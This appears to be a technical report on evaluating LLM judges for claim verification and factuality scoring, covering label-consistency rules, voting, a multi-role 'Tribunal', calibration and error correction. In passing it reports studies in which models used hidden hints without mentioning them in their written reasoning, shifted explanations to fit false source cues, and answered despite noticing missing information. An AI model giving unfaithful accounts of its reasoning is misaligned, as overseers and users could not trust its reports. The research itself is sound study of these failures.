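The rule that changed the Labor Day label is one of four. If the judge's reply breaks any of them, the label becomes NEI. The change is harmful if the judge's label was right, helpful if it was wrong and the reference label is NEI, and neutral if the old and new labels are both wrong. The table shows how the rules affected the labels for the 293 claims when the judge used the small stores of evidence.

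| Rule | Harmful | Beneficial | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Supports" or "refutes" needs at least one passage that the judge assessed the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm that the passages establish who said what, and when | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Passages that point in opposite directions require the label "conflicting evidence", and that label requires such passages | 0 | 3 | 2 |
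| "Supports" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Overall, the rules reduced the number of correct labels from 220 to 215. The number fell from 71 to 65 on AVeriTeC, rose by one on FEVER, and stayed the same on FEVER 2.0. The five neutral changes in the first row are the five mismatches. In each, the rule detected the contradiction but replaced one wrong label with another.

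Most of the harm came from the rule about reported statements, partly because a simple list of words triggers it. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020. The judge correctly refuted it, using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date. The word "declared" triggered the rule, and the second model call rejected the label, although the claim isn't about anyone's statement. In a claim about how much revenue goes to states in Nigeria, the noun "states" triggered the rule because the software treated it as a verb. The second call was also too strict when the rule did apply. It accepted only an explicit denial as a refutation, so it blocked refutations based on a story's satirical origin.

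With the full collections, the rules made 20 harmful changes and six beneficial ones. Across the ten judges, whose replies went through every rule except the one about reported statements, 57 changes were harmful and 22 beneficial. The net effect varied by judge, from a gain of four correct labels to a loss of 15. The judge that lost 15, Muse Glimmer 30B, often answered "supports" while reporting that the evidence covered only part of the claim. Its labels were mostly right and its coverage estimates were too low, but the rule relied on the estimates.

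Pavlíček and colleagues argue that a label is of little use to a reader if no passage backs it, however often such labels are right, so they don't conclude that systems should drop these rules. They recommend recording the label before and after applying the rules, because otherwise a faulty rule looks like an overcautious judge.

### Deriving the label from the passages

When a label contradicts the passage assessments, the software could use the assessments to correct it instead of falling back to NEI. This correction would have produced the reference label for all five mismatches in the audit and for 19 of the 27 across the ten judges. It would have worked for all the Qwen cases but fewer than half of the others, so developers should test it on their own model first.

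A program that always derived the label from single passages would create new errors. In two of the harmful changes, the judge correctly answered "supports" because two passages together established the claim. It had marked each as partial support, so no passage had the assessment the rule required. The rule would also mislabel the claim about Acme's founder, because none of its three passages supports it alone. The judge's prompt includes a field for sets of passages that settle a claim only together, but the model has to fill it in.

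Deriving the label from the assessments guarantees that the two match, but the assessments may still be wrong or may not describe what led the model to its answer.

### Consistent and faithful rationales

A rationale is consistent with a label if it gives reasons for that label, and faithful if it describes what led the model to choose it. A reader can check consistency from the reply alone, but not faithfulness. Suppose a verifier labels a claim "refutes" because its training data included a fact-check of the claim, then cites a retrieved passage that happens to fit. The rationale is consistent but not faithful, because the passage played no part in the decision.

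Researchers test faithfulness by changing something the rationale doesn't mention and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, reordering the passages changed the label for 100 of the 300 claims. A rationale for one of those labels that discusses only the passages' content may still be accurate, but it omits the effect of their order.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, apply the same idea to language models that judge summaries. The judge compares two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. It sees them with no information about their origin, with the correct origins, with the origins swapped, or with an impressive but meaningless badge. The summaries never change, so a judge that relies only on the text should give the same ranking and reasons each time. The researchers also measure how far the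 explanation shifts to fit the false origins when swapping them leaves the ranking unchanged.

Tapwal and colleagues found that these cues substantially influenced the judges' decisions and explanations. To reduce this influence, they have the judge write notes with quotations from the document, lock the notes, score each summary using only the notes, and then rank the summaries. This made the judges much less sensitive to the cues. The experiment tested summaries rather than claims, but a verifier's input can contain similar cues, such as the name of a well-known newspaper above a passage that doesn't settle the claim. They also cite two earlier studies in which models used hidden hints to reach an answer but often didn't mention the hints in their written reasoning.

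However, reasoning written before a label does affect it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted models during their reasoning and measured the probability of each label at that point. In one case, the probability of labelling a harmless message "unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% by the end. Usually the effect was more helpful. Without reasoning, Llama 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning corrected 705 of these labels and introduced 63 new errors of the same kind. The labels depended on whether the model reasoned, but this doesn't establish that the reasons it wrote down were what changed them.

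### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model can also notice in its reasoning that information is missing and then answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on questions that could not be answered from the information provided. Another language model read their reasoning to check whether they had noticed that information was missing. The table shows how often each model noticed and how often it declined to answer.

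| | DeepSeek-R1 14B: noticed | Declined | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| With a prompt to check the information first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Trained to judge first, then solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The original models declined in only about 40% of the cases where they had identified a missing fact. In the rest, they typically assumed a value for it. Prompting raised the share of these cases in which they declined to over 90%, so the models could act on the gaps they identified when instructed to.

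In the third version, the model must first review the information and conclude whether it can answer the question. If it can't, it must stop there. Training rewards the model when its final behaviour matches that conclusion. As in the audit's reply format, the decision comes near the beginning, but here the model writes out its check before deciding. This training also causes some unnecessary caution. On questions with sufficient information, the trained DeepSeek model declined 7.6% of the time, and its share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, while Qwen's fell from 97.5% to 93.4%.

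Like other results from question answering, these percentages may not carry over to claim verification. The closest figure for a verifier comes from *LLMpedia*, where software changed 2.3% of "refuted" verdicts because the judge's explanation described a gap in the evidence. The true rate could be higher, since the software only detects certain wordings.

### Asking the same question again

The audit's judge did not always give the same label to identical text, so its labels do not follow reliably from the evidence. When it received the same text a second time, it changed 20 labels. Seven went from right to wrong, four from wrong to right, and nine from one wrong label to another. With the full collections, 32 labels changed.

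The variation seems to come at least partly from how the server ran the model. During the main comparison, the server reloaded the model about a hundred times an hour. Pavlíček and colleagues later kept one copy loaded throughout and compared two versions of the system on claims where both sent the judge the same text. One version was right and the other wrong on 1 of 248 such claims, down from 5 of 245 before. They didn't isolate the cause, and one unusual run remains unexplained. Before comparing two prompts, it therefore helps to run one of them twice to see how much the results vary by themselves.

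A system can use this variation by voting. In the 300-claim study, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen judge labelled 186 claims correctly in a single run. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran it five times with the passages in different orders and took the majority label, it labelled 196 correctly. Voting corrected 17 wrong labels and made seven correct ones wrong. Nearly all of the gain was on refuted claims, where correct labels rose from 74 to 83. Up to four of the ten extra correct labels may come from avoiding unusable replies, since the single run had four and the vote had none.

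The gain is modest because the five readings mostly make the same errors. When the vote and the single judge were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label in 81 of 94 cases. In an earlier test on 100 claims with retrieved web pages, a vote over eight readings got 48 right and a single reading got 50.

### Several roles instead of several votes

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which several model calls have different roles and software derives the label from their findings.

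1. Two calls, an advocate and a challenger, each select quotations from the passages and state whether these support or refute the claim.
2. The software checks that each quotation really appears in the passage.
3. Another call, the auditor, decides what the quotations establish, without seeing what the first two calls said about them.
4. The software accepts a finding only if the auditor agrees with it and it passes some further rules. If all accepted findings support the claim, the label is "supports", and if all refute it, the label is "refutes". With no accepted findings, the procedure abstains.

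In a final call, the model writes an explanation but can't change the label. The table compares the procedure with the single judge and the vote. All three use the same model in every role. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

| | Correct (of 300) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
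| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| Single judge, with the Tribunal's label whenever it reaches one | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge had labelled correctly. When it did decide, it was about as accurate as the judge, at 78% compared with 75%. When its labels replaced the judge's, they corrected 16 errors and introduced 7. This is practically the same result as the vote's, at a similar cost.

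The Tribunal's supposed advantage is a record of quotations that a reader can inspect. The label follows from that record by design, but the record can be wrong. As with any other procedure, even a correct label can rest on bad reasoning. In an earlier test with retrieved web pages, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's labels, but two of those corrections rested on faulty reasoning.

The software can also block good reasoning. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and the passages gave shares of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three single judges labelled the claim as refuted. In the Tribunal with a larger Qwen model, both proposers cited the figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the procedure abstained because one rule required the claim to state the period of the comparison, and it didn't. The five other versions, which used different models, also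 abstained.

Comparing those versions also showed that the auditor matters most. Two versions with the same auditor reached the same outcome for 85% to 95% of the claims, even if different models had proposed the quotations. Versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. The Tribunal is thus close to a second judge that reads individual quotations, and a developer would do best to choose the auditor by how well it performs as a judge.

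### Confidence after reasoning

A system that abstains when a label's probability is low relies on wrong labels having lower probabilities than right ones. Reasoning can reduce that difference even when it improves accuracy.

Suppose a verifier scores 1,000 faithful answers and 100 unfaithful ones by how likely each is to be unfaithful. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged at 0.5 or above | Flagged at 0.9 or above |
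|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 75 unfaithful, 60 faithful | 40 unfaithful, 8 faithful |
| With reasoning | 80 unfaithful, 30 faithful | 78 unfaithful, 28 faithful |

With a threshold of 0.5, reasoning reduces the number of errors from 85 to 50. But suppose the user can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of the faithful answers, or ten answers. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.9 meets this limit and catches 40 unfaithful answers. With reasoning, the same threshold produces 28 false alarms. The user has to raise the threshold further, into a range where right and wrong labels have almost the same score, and may then miss most of the unfaithful answers.

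Chegini and colleagues found this pattern in two tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that aren't faithful to a given context. Unfaithful answers include those that contradict the context and those that add to it, so the second task resembles claim verification with "refutes" and "not enough information" merged. With false alarms limited to 1%, a Llama model trained to detect unsafe text identified 40.0% of it without reasoning but only 13.8% with reasoning. After reasoning, most of the model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for wrong labels. Under the same limit, a similar model trained to detect unfaithful answers also did better without reasoning on most datasets.

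One could instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the share of unsafe text the model caught when false alarms were limited to 1%.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

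Reasoning made the stated confidence more useful, but still less useful than the label probability. On several datasets, using stated confidence caught nothing under the 1% limit. The researchers suggest that stated confidence is too coarse for a precise threshold because many cases get the same number. The audit's rule about matching passages also relies on stated confidence, but its threshold of 0.6 needs much less precision.

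The loss isn't universal. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, again with false alarms limited to 1%. Even at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, reasoning produced false alarms on only 2.4% of the faithful answers, so there were few confident errors to reduce detection under the 1% limit.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, report a similar narrowing of probabilities in models that rate answers from 1 to 9. Suppose a model gives two answers a 60% chance of a 7 each, but gives the first a 40% chance of an 8 and the second a 40% chance of a 6. The average ratings are 7.4 and 6.6, which favor the first answer. If the model reasons first and settles firmly on 7 for both, that difference disappears. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,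 reasoning reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's ratings from 0.103 to 0.039. When answers were compared by average rating, Llama 3.1 8B's choices matched people's preferences 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it.

Reasoning did help smaller models when they had to compare two answers directly. On one dataset, Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate text, chose correctly 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. The comparison was apparently so hard for the model that reasoning helped more than losing information in the probabilities hurt.

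None of these experiments used all three labels, but the same problem could affect a verifier that abstains when its label's probability falls below a threshold. If almost every label has a probability above 0.95 after reasoning, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 changes very few of its outputs. Before choosing a threshold, a developer should therefore plot the probabilities of correct and incorrect predictions separately for each label.

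Chegini and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to instruct QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. This raised the share it caught with reasoning on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but across the datasets it still did better without reasoning. The second remedy, averaging the scores with and without reasoning, worked better. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of the unfaithful answers, more than either score alone, and on the other datasets it generally matched or beat the better of the two. However, averaging requires the model to judge every case twice.

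## From labels to a score for a generated text

Someone choosing between two language models usually wants a single accuracy score for each, not a list of labelled claims. The simplest score is the share of claims with a particular label. The shares for "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information" (NEI) add up to 100%, but many evaluations publish only one of them. Another common score is the share of settled claims, meaning those labelled "supports" or "refutes", that are supported. Two hypothetical answers to the same question show which kind of answer does well on each score.

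| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| Supported | 9 (90%) | 28 (70%) |
| Refuted | 0 (0%) | 2 (5%) |
| NEI | 1 (10%) | 10 (25%) |
| Supported share of settled claims | 100% | 93% |

The short answer does better on every percentage, although the long one contains three times as many supported claims. The supported share favours a model that keeps to a few well-documented facts, and an unconfirmed claim lowers it as much as a refuted one. The refuted share favours claims about obscure subjects, since a model could keep it at zero by inventing details about a village that no source describes. The supported share of settled claims has the same weakness, since a text with one supported claim and 99 NEI claims would score 100%. The NEI share shows how much of the text the evidence doesn't settle, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

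The averaging method also affects the score. Pooling the claims from both answers gives a supported share of 37 out of 50, or 74%. Averaging the two percentages gives 80%, because the short answer then counts as much as the long one.

### Scoring an encyclopedia

The share of supported claims became a standard measure with FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which splits a text into small claims and labels each one supported or not supported by checking it against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extended the search for evidence to Google. VeriScore (2024) scored only verifiable claims and added a third label. *LLMpedia* adopted VeriScore's three labels.

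In a random sample of 1,000 articles from the encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote, 567 had a matching Wikipedia page. For those articles, the supported share was 68.4% counting all claims and 97.1% counting only the claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. A writer could therefore describe the same articles as 68% or 97% accurate. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the 30.5% of claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted.

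The evidence source changes the score as well. *LLMpedia* checked the sample against a web search that filtered out low-quality sites. It found usable pages for 779 of the 1,000 subjects, and the supported share was 56.5%. The web and Wikipedia scores cover different subjects, so the lower web score doesn't show that the web is worse evidence. Of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, 122 had no usable web page either, so they weren't scored. Claims about such poorly documented subjects may well be less reliable than the rest.

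A comparison with Grokipedia, the model-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's xAI, used articles from both encyclopedias on the same 1,000 subjects, which were among the most edited in Wikipedia.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Supported by web pages | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Refuted by web pages | 0.7% | 1.7% |
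| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

LLMpedia's lead over Grokipedia in supported claims shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9 when the evidence comes from the web instead of Wikipedia. Article length may explain part of the larger gap. Grokipedia's longer articles have more room for details that Wikipedia omits, and the judge checked at most ten claims per article, so it covered a smaller share of the long ones. The difference in refuted claims is the same size with both sources, which makes it better evidence that LLMpedia is more accurate.

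### Scoring research reports

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores long reports that AI research systems write on 50 tasks in 13 fields. The evidence for each claim is the source the report cites. Only 62.5% of the claims that needed a source had their own citation. A language model traces the others back to a citation in an earlier sentence, which raises the share the verifier can check to about 91%. The factuality score is the number of supported claims divided by the number that need outside evidence. The verifier has only two labels, so this score doesn't separate refuted claims from claims that lack enough evidence to judge.

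To account for unreliable sources as well, Han and colleagues combine factuality with measures of the citations and sources into a score out of ten, which they call information integrity. GPT-5.2 scored 1.07 without reasoning or web search, 2.11 with reasoning, and 5.57 with both. OpenAI's deep research system scored highest, at 6.97. Most parts of the score depend on citations, and a model that cannot search has few sources to cite, so the score of 1.07 doesn't mean that only a tenth of GPT-5.2's claims were true.

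Another of their measures counts claims instead of calculating a proportion. A report gets the top mark once it has 136 claims that are either supported or need no source. This removes the advantage of saying little, but it rewards padding up to 136 claims. Web search also slightly lowered GPT-5.2's mark for the soundness of its analysis, from 6.21 to 6.05, a drop that no factuality score would measure.

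### The same claims with two verifiers

All these scores treat the verifier's labels as correct. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, show how much the choice of verifier can matter. They audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from users' comments, using 2,000 claims from its answers. For each claim, they assembled three sets of evidence: the comments the answer quotes, those it lists as sources without quoting, and the eight most similar comments among those it doesn't show from the same discussions.

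A seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported by any of the three sets. GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, found 11.0% unsupported. Both models flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Their agreement was moderate on the quoted comments (kappa 0.42) but hardly better than chance on the comments that the answer didn't show (kappa 0.09). Those comments were in the evidence only because they resembled the claim, which makes them hard to judge.

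The true rate of unsupported claims could be below 8.7% or above 31.1%. Both verifiers may reject a sound claim because the answer paraphrases its source heavily, and both may accept an unsound one. Goyal and colleagues therefore say that the true rate cannot be identified from these results. They are more confident in comparisons between topics, because answers about finance had the highest unsupported share with both verifiers, at 37.5% and 13.5%.

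Checking a sample by hand shows whether a verifier wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects more claims. Experts checked 100 claims for Han and colleagues and found 82 supported and 5 unsupported; the other 13 presumably had sources that would not open. The chosen verifier was 77.0% accurate, or right on 67 of the 87 labelled claims. Always answering "supported" would have been right for 94% of them. Since only five claims were unsupported, at least 15 of the verifier's 20 errors must have been rejections of supported claims. It would therefore have reported that between 71% and 83% of the labelled claims were supported, while the experts found that 94% were.

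### Correcting a score for known errors

If we know a verifier's error rates, we can work out the true share of each label from the reported shares. Suppose 60% of the claims in a text are supported, 10% are refuted and 30% are NEI, and the verifier labels them as follows.

| Correct label | Labelled supports | Labelled refutes | Labelled NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Refutes | 5% | 80% | 15% |
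| NEI | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The reported supported share is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.635. The same calculation gives 12.2% refuted and 24.3% NEI. The verifier mislabels a fifth of the claims, but the supported share is only 3.5 points too high because many of the errors cancel out.

Someone who knows the table and the reported shares, but not the true shares s, r and n, can write down three equations:

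0.90s + 0.05r + 0.30n = 0.635

0.02s + 0.80r + 0.10n = 0.122

0.08s + 0.15r + 0.60n = 0.243

The shares add up to 1, so n = 1 − s − r. Substituting this into the first two equations gives

0.60s − 0.25r = 0.335

−0.08s + 0.70r = 0.022,

and the solution is s = 0.60, r = 0.10 and therefore n = 0.30. In matrix terms, this inverts the error table and applies the result to the reported shares. The correction applies only to the shares. It can't show which individual claims have the wrong label.

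With two labels, the calculation reduces to a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade answers. Let sensitivity be the share of supported claims that the verifier labels supported, and specificity the share of unsupported claims that it labels unsupported. Then

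true supported share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a reported share of 70%, the corrected share is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. If the verifier had reported 90%, the corrected share would be 100%, so the same verifier can overrate one text and underrate another. The formula works even if the hand-checked claims have a different mix of labels from the new text, as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same.

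*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether 65,704 pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The error rates came from 164 hand-labelled pairs. The model wrongly called 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs similar, so the correction subtracts 3.2 points from the reported share and divides by 0.84. A reported 10% becomes about 8%, and a reported 3.2% becomes zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many. Refuted claims are often just as rare, so if a verifier wrongly refutes even 1% of the other claims, most of a refuted share of 1.2% could be false alarms.

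### When the correction fails

The error rates have to be measured on material similar to the text being scored. Suppose the researchers measured them on a dataset whose NEI claims came with unrelated passages, which are easy to dismiss. The last row of the table might then be 5%, 5% and 90%. Solving the equations with these rates gives 68.8% supported, 12.4% refuted and 18.8% NEI, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figures.

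A published accuracy is even less useful, because it doesn't separate the two kinds of error. The MiniCheck model in the Reddit audit has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on its usual benchmark, which is the average of the share of supported claims it accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Rates of 85% and 69.8% give that average, and so do rates of 72% and 82.8%. The corrected unsupported share on Reddit is about 25% with the first pair and about 1.5% with the second.

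Correcting two models' scores with one set of error rates can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity for Gemma added up to 1.09, where guessing would give 1. The correction divides by the amount above 1, so when the sum is close to 1, any mistake in the error rates is magnified. A different method, which used human labels for each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9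 points.

This is a reason for caution about the finance result on Reddit, because two verifiers that agree on a ranking may both be less accurate on the same kind of text.

Small samples can distort the corrected shares even when the material is right. Suppose the researchers measured the last row of the table on 30 NEI claims. On average the verifier would label nine of them "supports", but six or twelve would not be unusual. If the number of correct NEI labels rose or fell to make up the difference, the corrected NEI share would be 25% with six and 37% with twelve. For the two-label example above, with 200 hand-labelled claims, half of them supported, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus eight percentage points, however many claims the verifier labels.

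It can therefore be better to skip the verifier and report the result of the hand check. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task in which judges predict which of two answers people prefer. With the same number of human labels, none of the seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did give a more precise estimate.

The correction also fails if the verifier never reports the error in question. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that judge transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no failures. The formula then returns zero or a negative number. A reader cannot put a limit on the true rate from a reported rate of 0% without independent human labels.

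### Hand-checking the text itself

A simpler correction is possible when the hand-checked claims come from the text being scored. People can label a sample of the claims that the verifier gave each label, instead of measuring how the verifier labels supported claims. For the invented verifier above, checking 100 claims with each label would give roughly these results.

| Verifier's label | Share of the text | People say supported | Refuted | NEI |
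|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 63.5% | 85 | 1 | 14 |
| Refutes | 12.2% | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| NEI | 24.3% | 20 | 6 | 74 |

The corrected supported share is 0.635 × 0.85 + 0.122 × 0.10 + 0.243 × 0.20, or about 60%. This calculation doesn't require solving equations or dividing by a small number, which would magnify errors. But the sample is hard to reuse, because a "supports" label is more likely to be wrong on a text with fewer supported claims, even if the verifier behaves the same way.

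*LLMpedia* includes a check of this kind, in which a person reviewed 33 claims with each label against Wikipedia. The person agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. Weighting these results by each label's share of the real articles would lower the supported share from 68.4% to between 60% and 62%. About 60% of all claims would have a "supported" verdict that the person agreed with, and the other two labels could add at most two points. The paper argues that the disagreements largely cancel out, since the person counted 37 supported claims where the judge had 33. But a third of that sample consisted of "refuted" verdicts, which make up only about 1% of the verdicts in the real articles, so the disagreements don't cancel out there.

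That estimate is rough because it is based on four disagreements about "supported" verdicts. The published counts also conflict. Agreement on 81.8% of 33 "refuted" verdicts would mean the person labeled at least 27 claims "refuted", but the person's total for that label is 24.

### Does benchmark accuracy carry over to generated text?

A good benchmark score may not guarantee a good factuality score, so hand-checking may still be needed despite the expense. The verifier that Han and colleagues chose was 88.5% accurate on a test set built by negating supported claims or changing their numbers, but 77.0% accurate on the reports' own claims. Its main fault on the real reports was rejecting many true claims, which the altered claims can't reveal because they only test whether a verifier notices false statements.

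In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the kinds of reasoning needed for nine widely used datasets. They collected 24,100 explanations from GPT-4o mini, filtered like ThinknCheck's training data, and sorted them by type of reasoning. In most, the model found a passage that matched the claim. Checking a claim step by step was rare, at most about 0.9% of the examples in any dataset. Noticing that the document lacks the information accounts for under 1% of the examples in one dataset and over 70% in another, so a high score on the first would be a poor measure of how a verifier handles missing evidence.

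The filtering probably makes the examples look easier than they are. It removed about a fifth of them because GPT-4o mini disagreed with the label, and those probably include many that need more than matching. The explanations also show how one model justified its answers, which may not be the reasoning a claim requires. Still, matching alone can fail. When a document gave the boiling point of water as 212°F, the large MiniCheck model rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C.

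Rao and Callison-Burch also classified the errors of a small verifier trained on these explanations. On the general datasets, its most common error was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document, which raises the supported share. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution, which lowers that share. A benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether a verifier will make a new text look more or less supported than it is. Measuring a verifier's accuracy on newly generated text directly requires testing it on a sample of that text.

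### What to report

A factuality report should give the supported, refuted and not-enough-information shares, the number of claims, and whether the shares are calculated over all claims or averaged across texts. A reader can calculate any of the other percentages from the counts for each text, but can't recover the three shares from a single score. If the verifier has only two labels, the report should call the second share "unsupported" rather than "false".

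The hand check needs a table like the one above, with counts for each label instead of an overall agreement rate. Rare labels need extra claims, since a random sample of 200 claims from LLMpedia would contain about two refuted ones. Fiedler also recommends stating whether the figures are raw or corrected, where the error rates come from, and what the confidence intervals cover. When comparing two models, each needs its own hand-checked sample, at least until the samples show that the verifier has similar error rates on both.

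The report should also name the evidence source and its date, the number of passages per claim and the standard of proof. It should state how many texts the search found nothing usable for. Without that count, readers of the LLMpedia results would not know that the 68.4% applies to 567 of the 1,000 articles.
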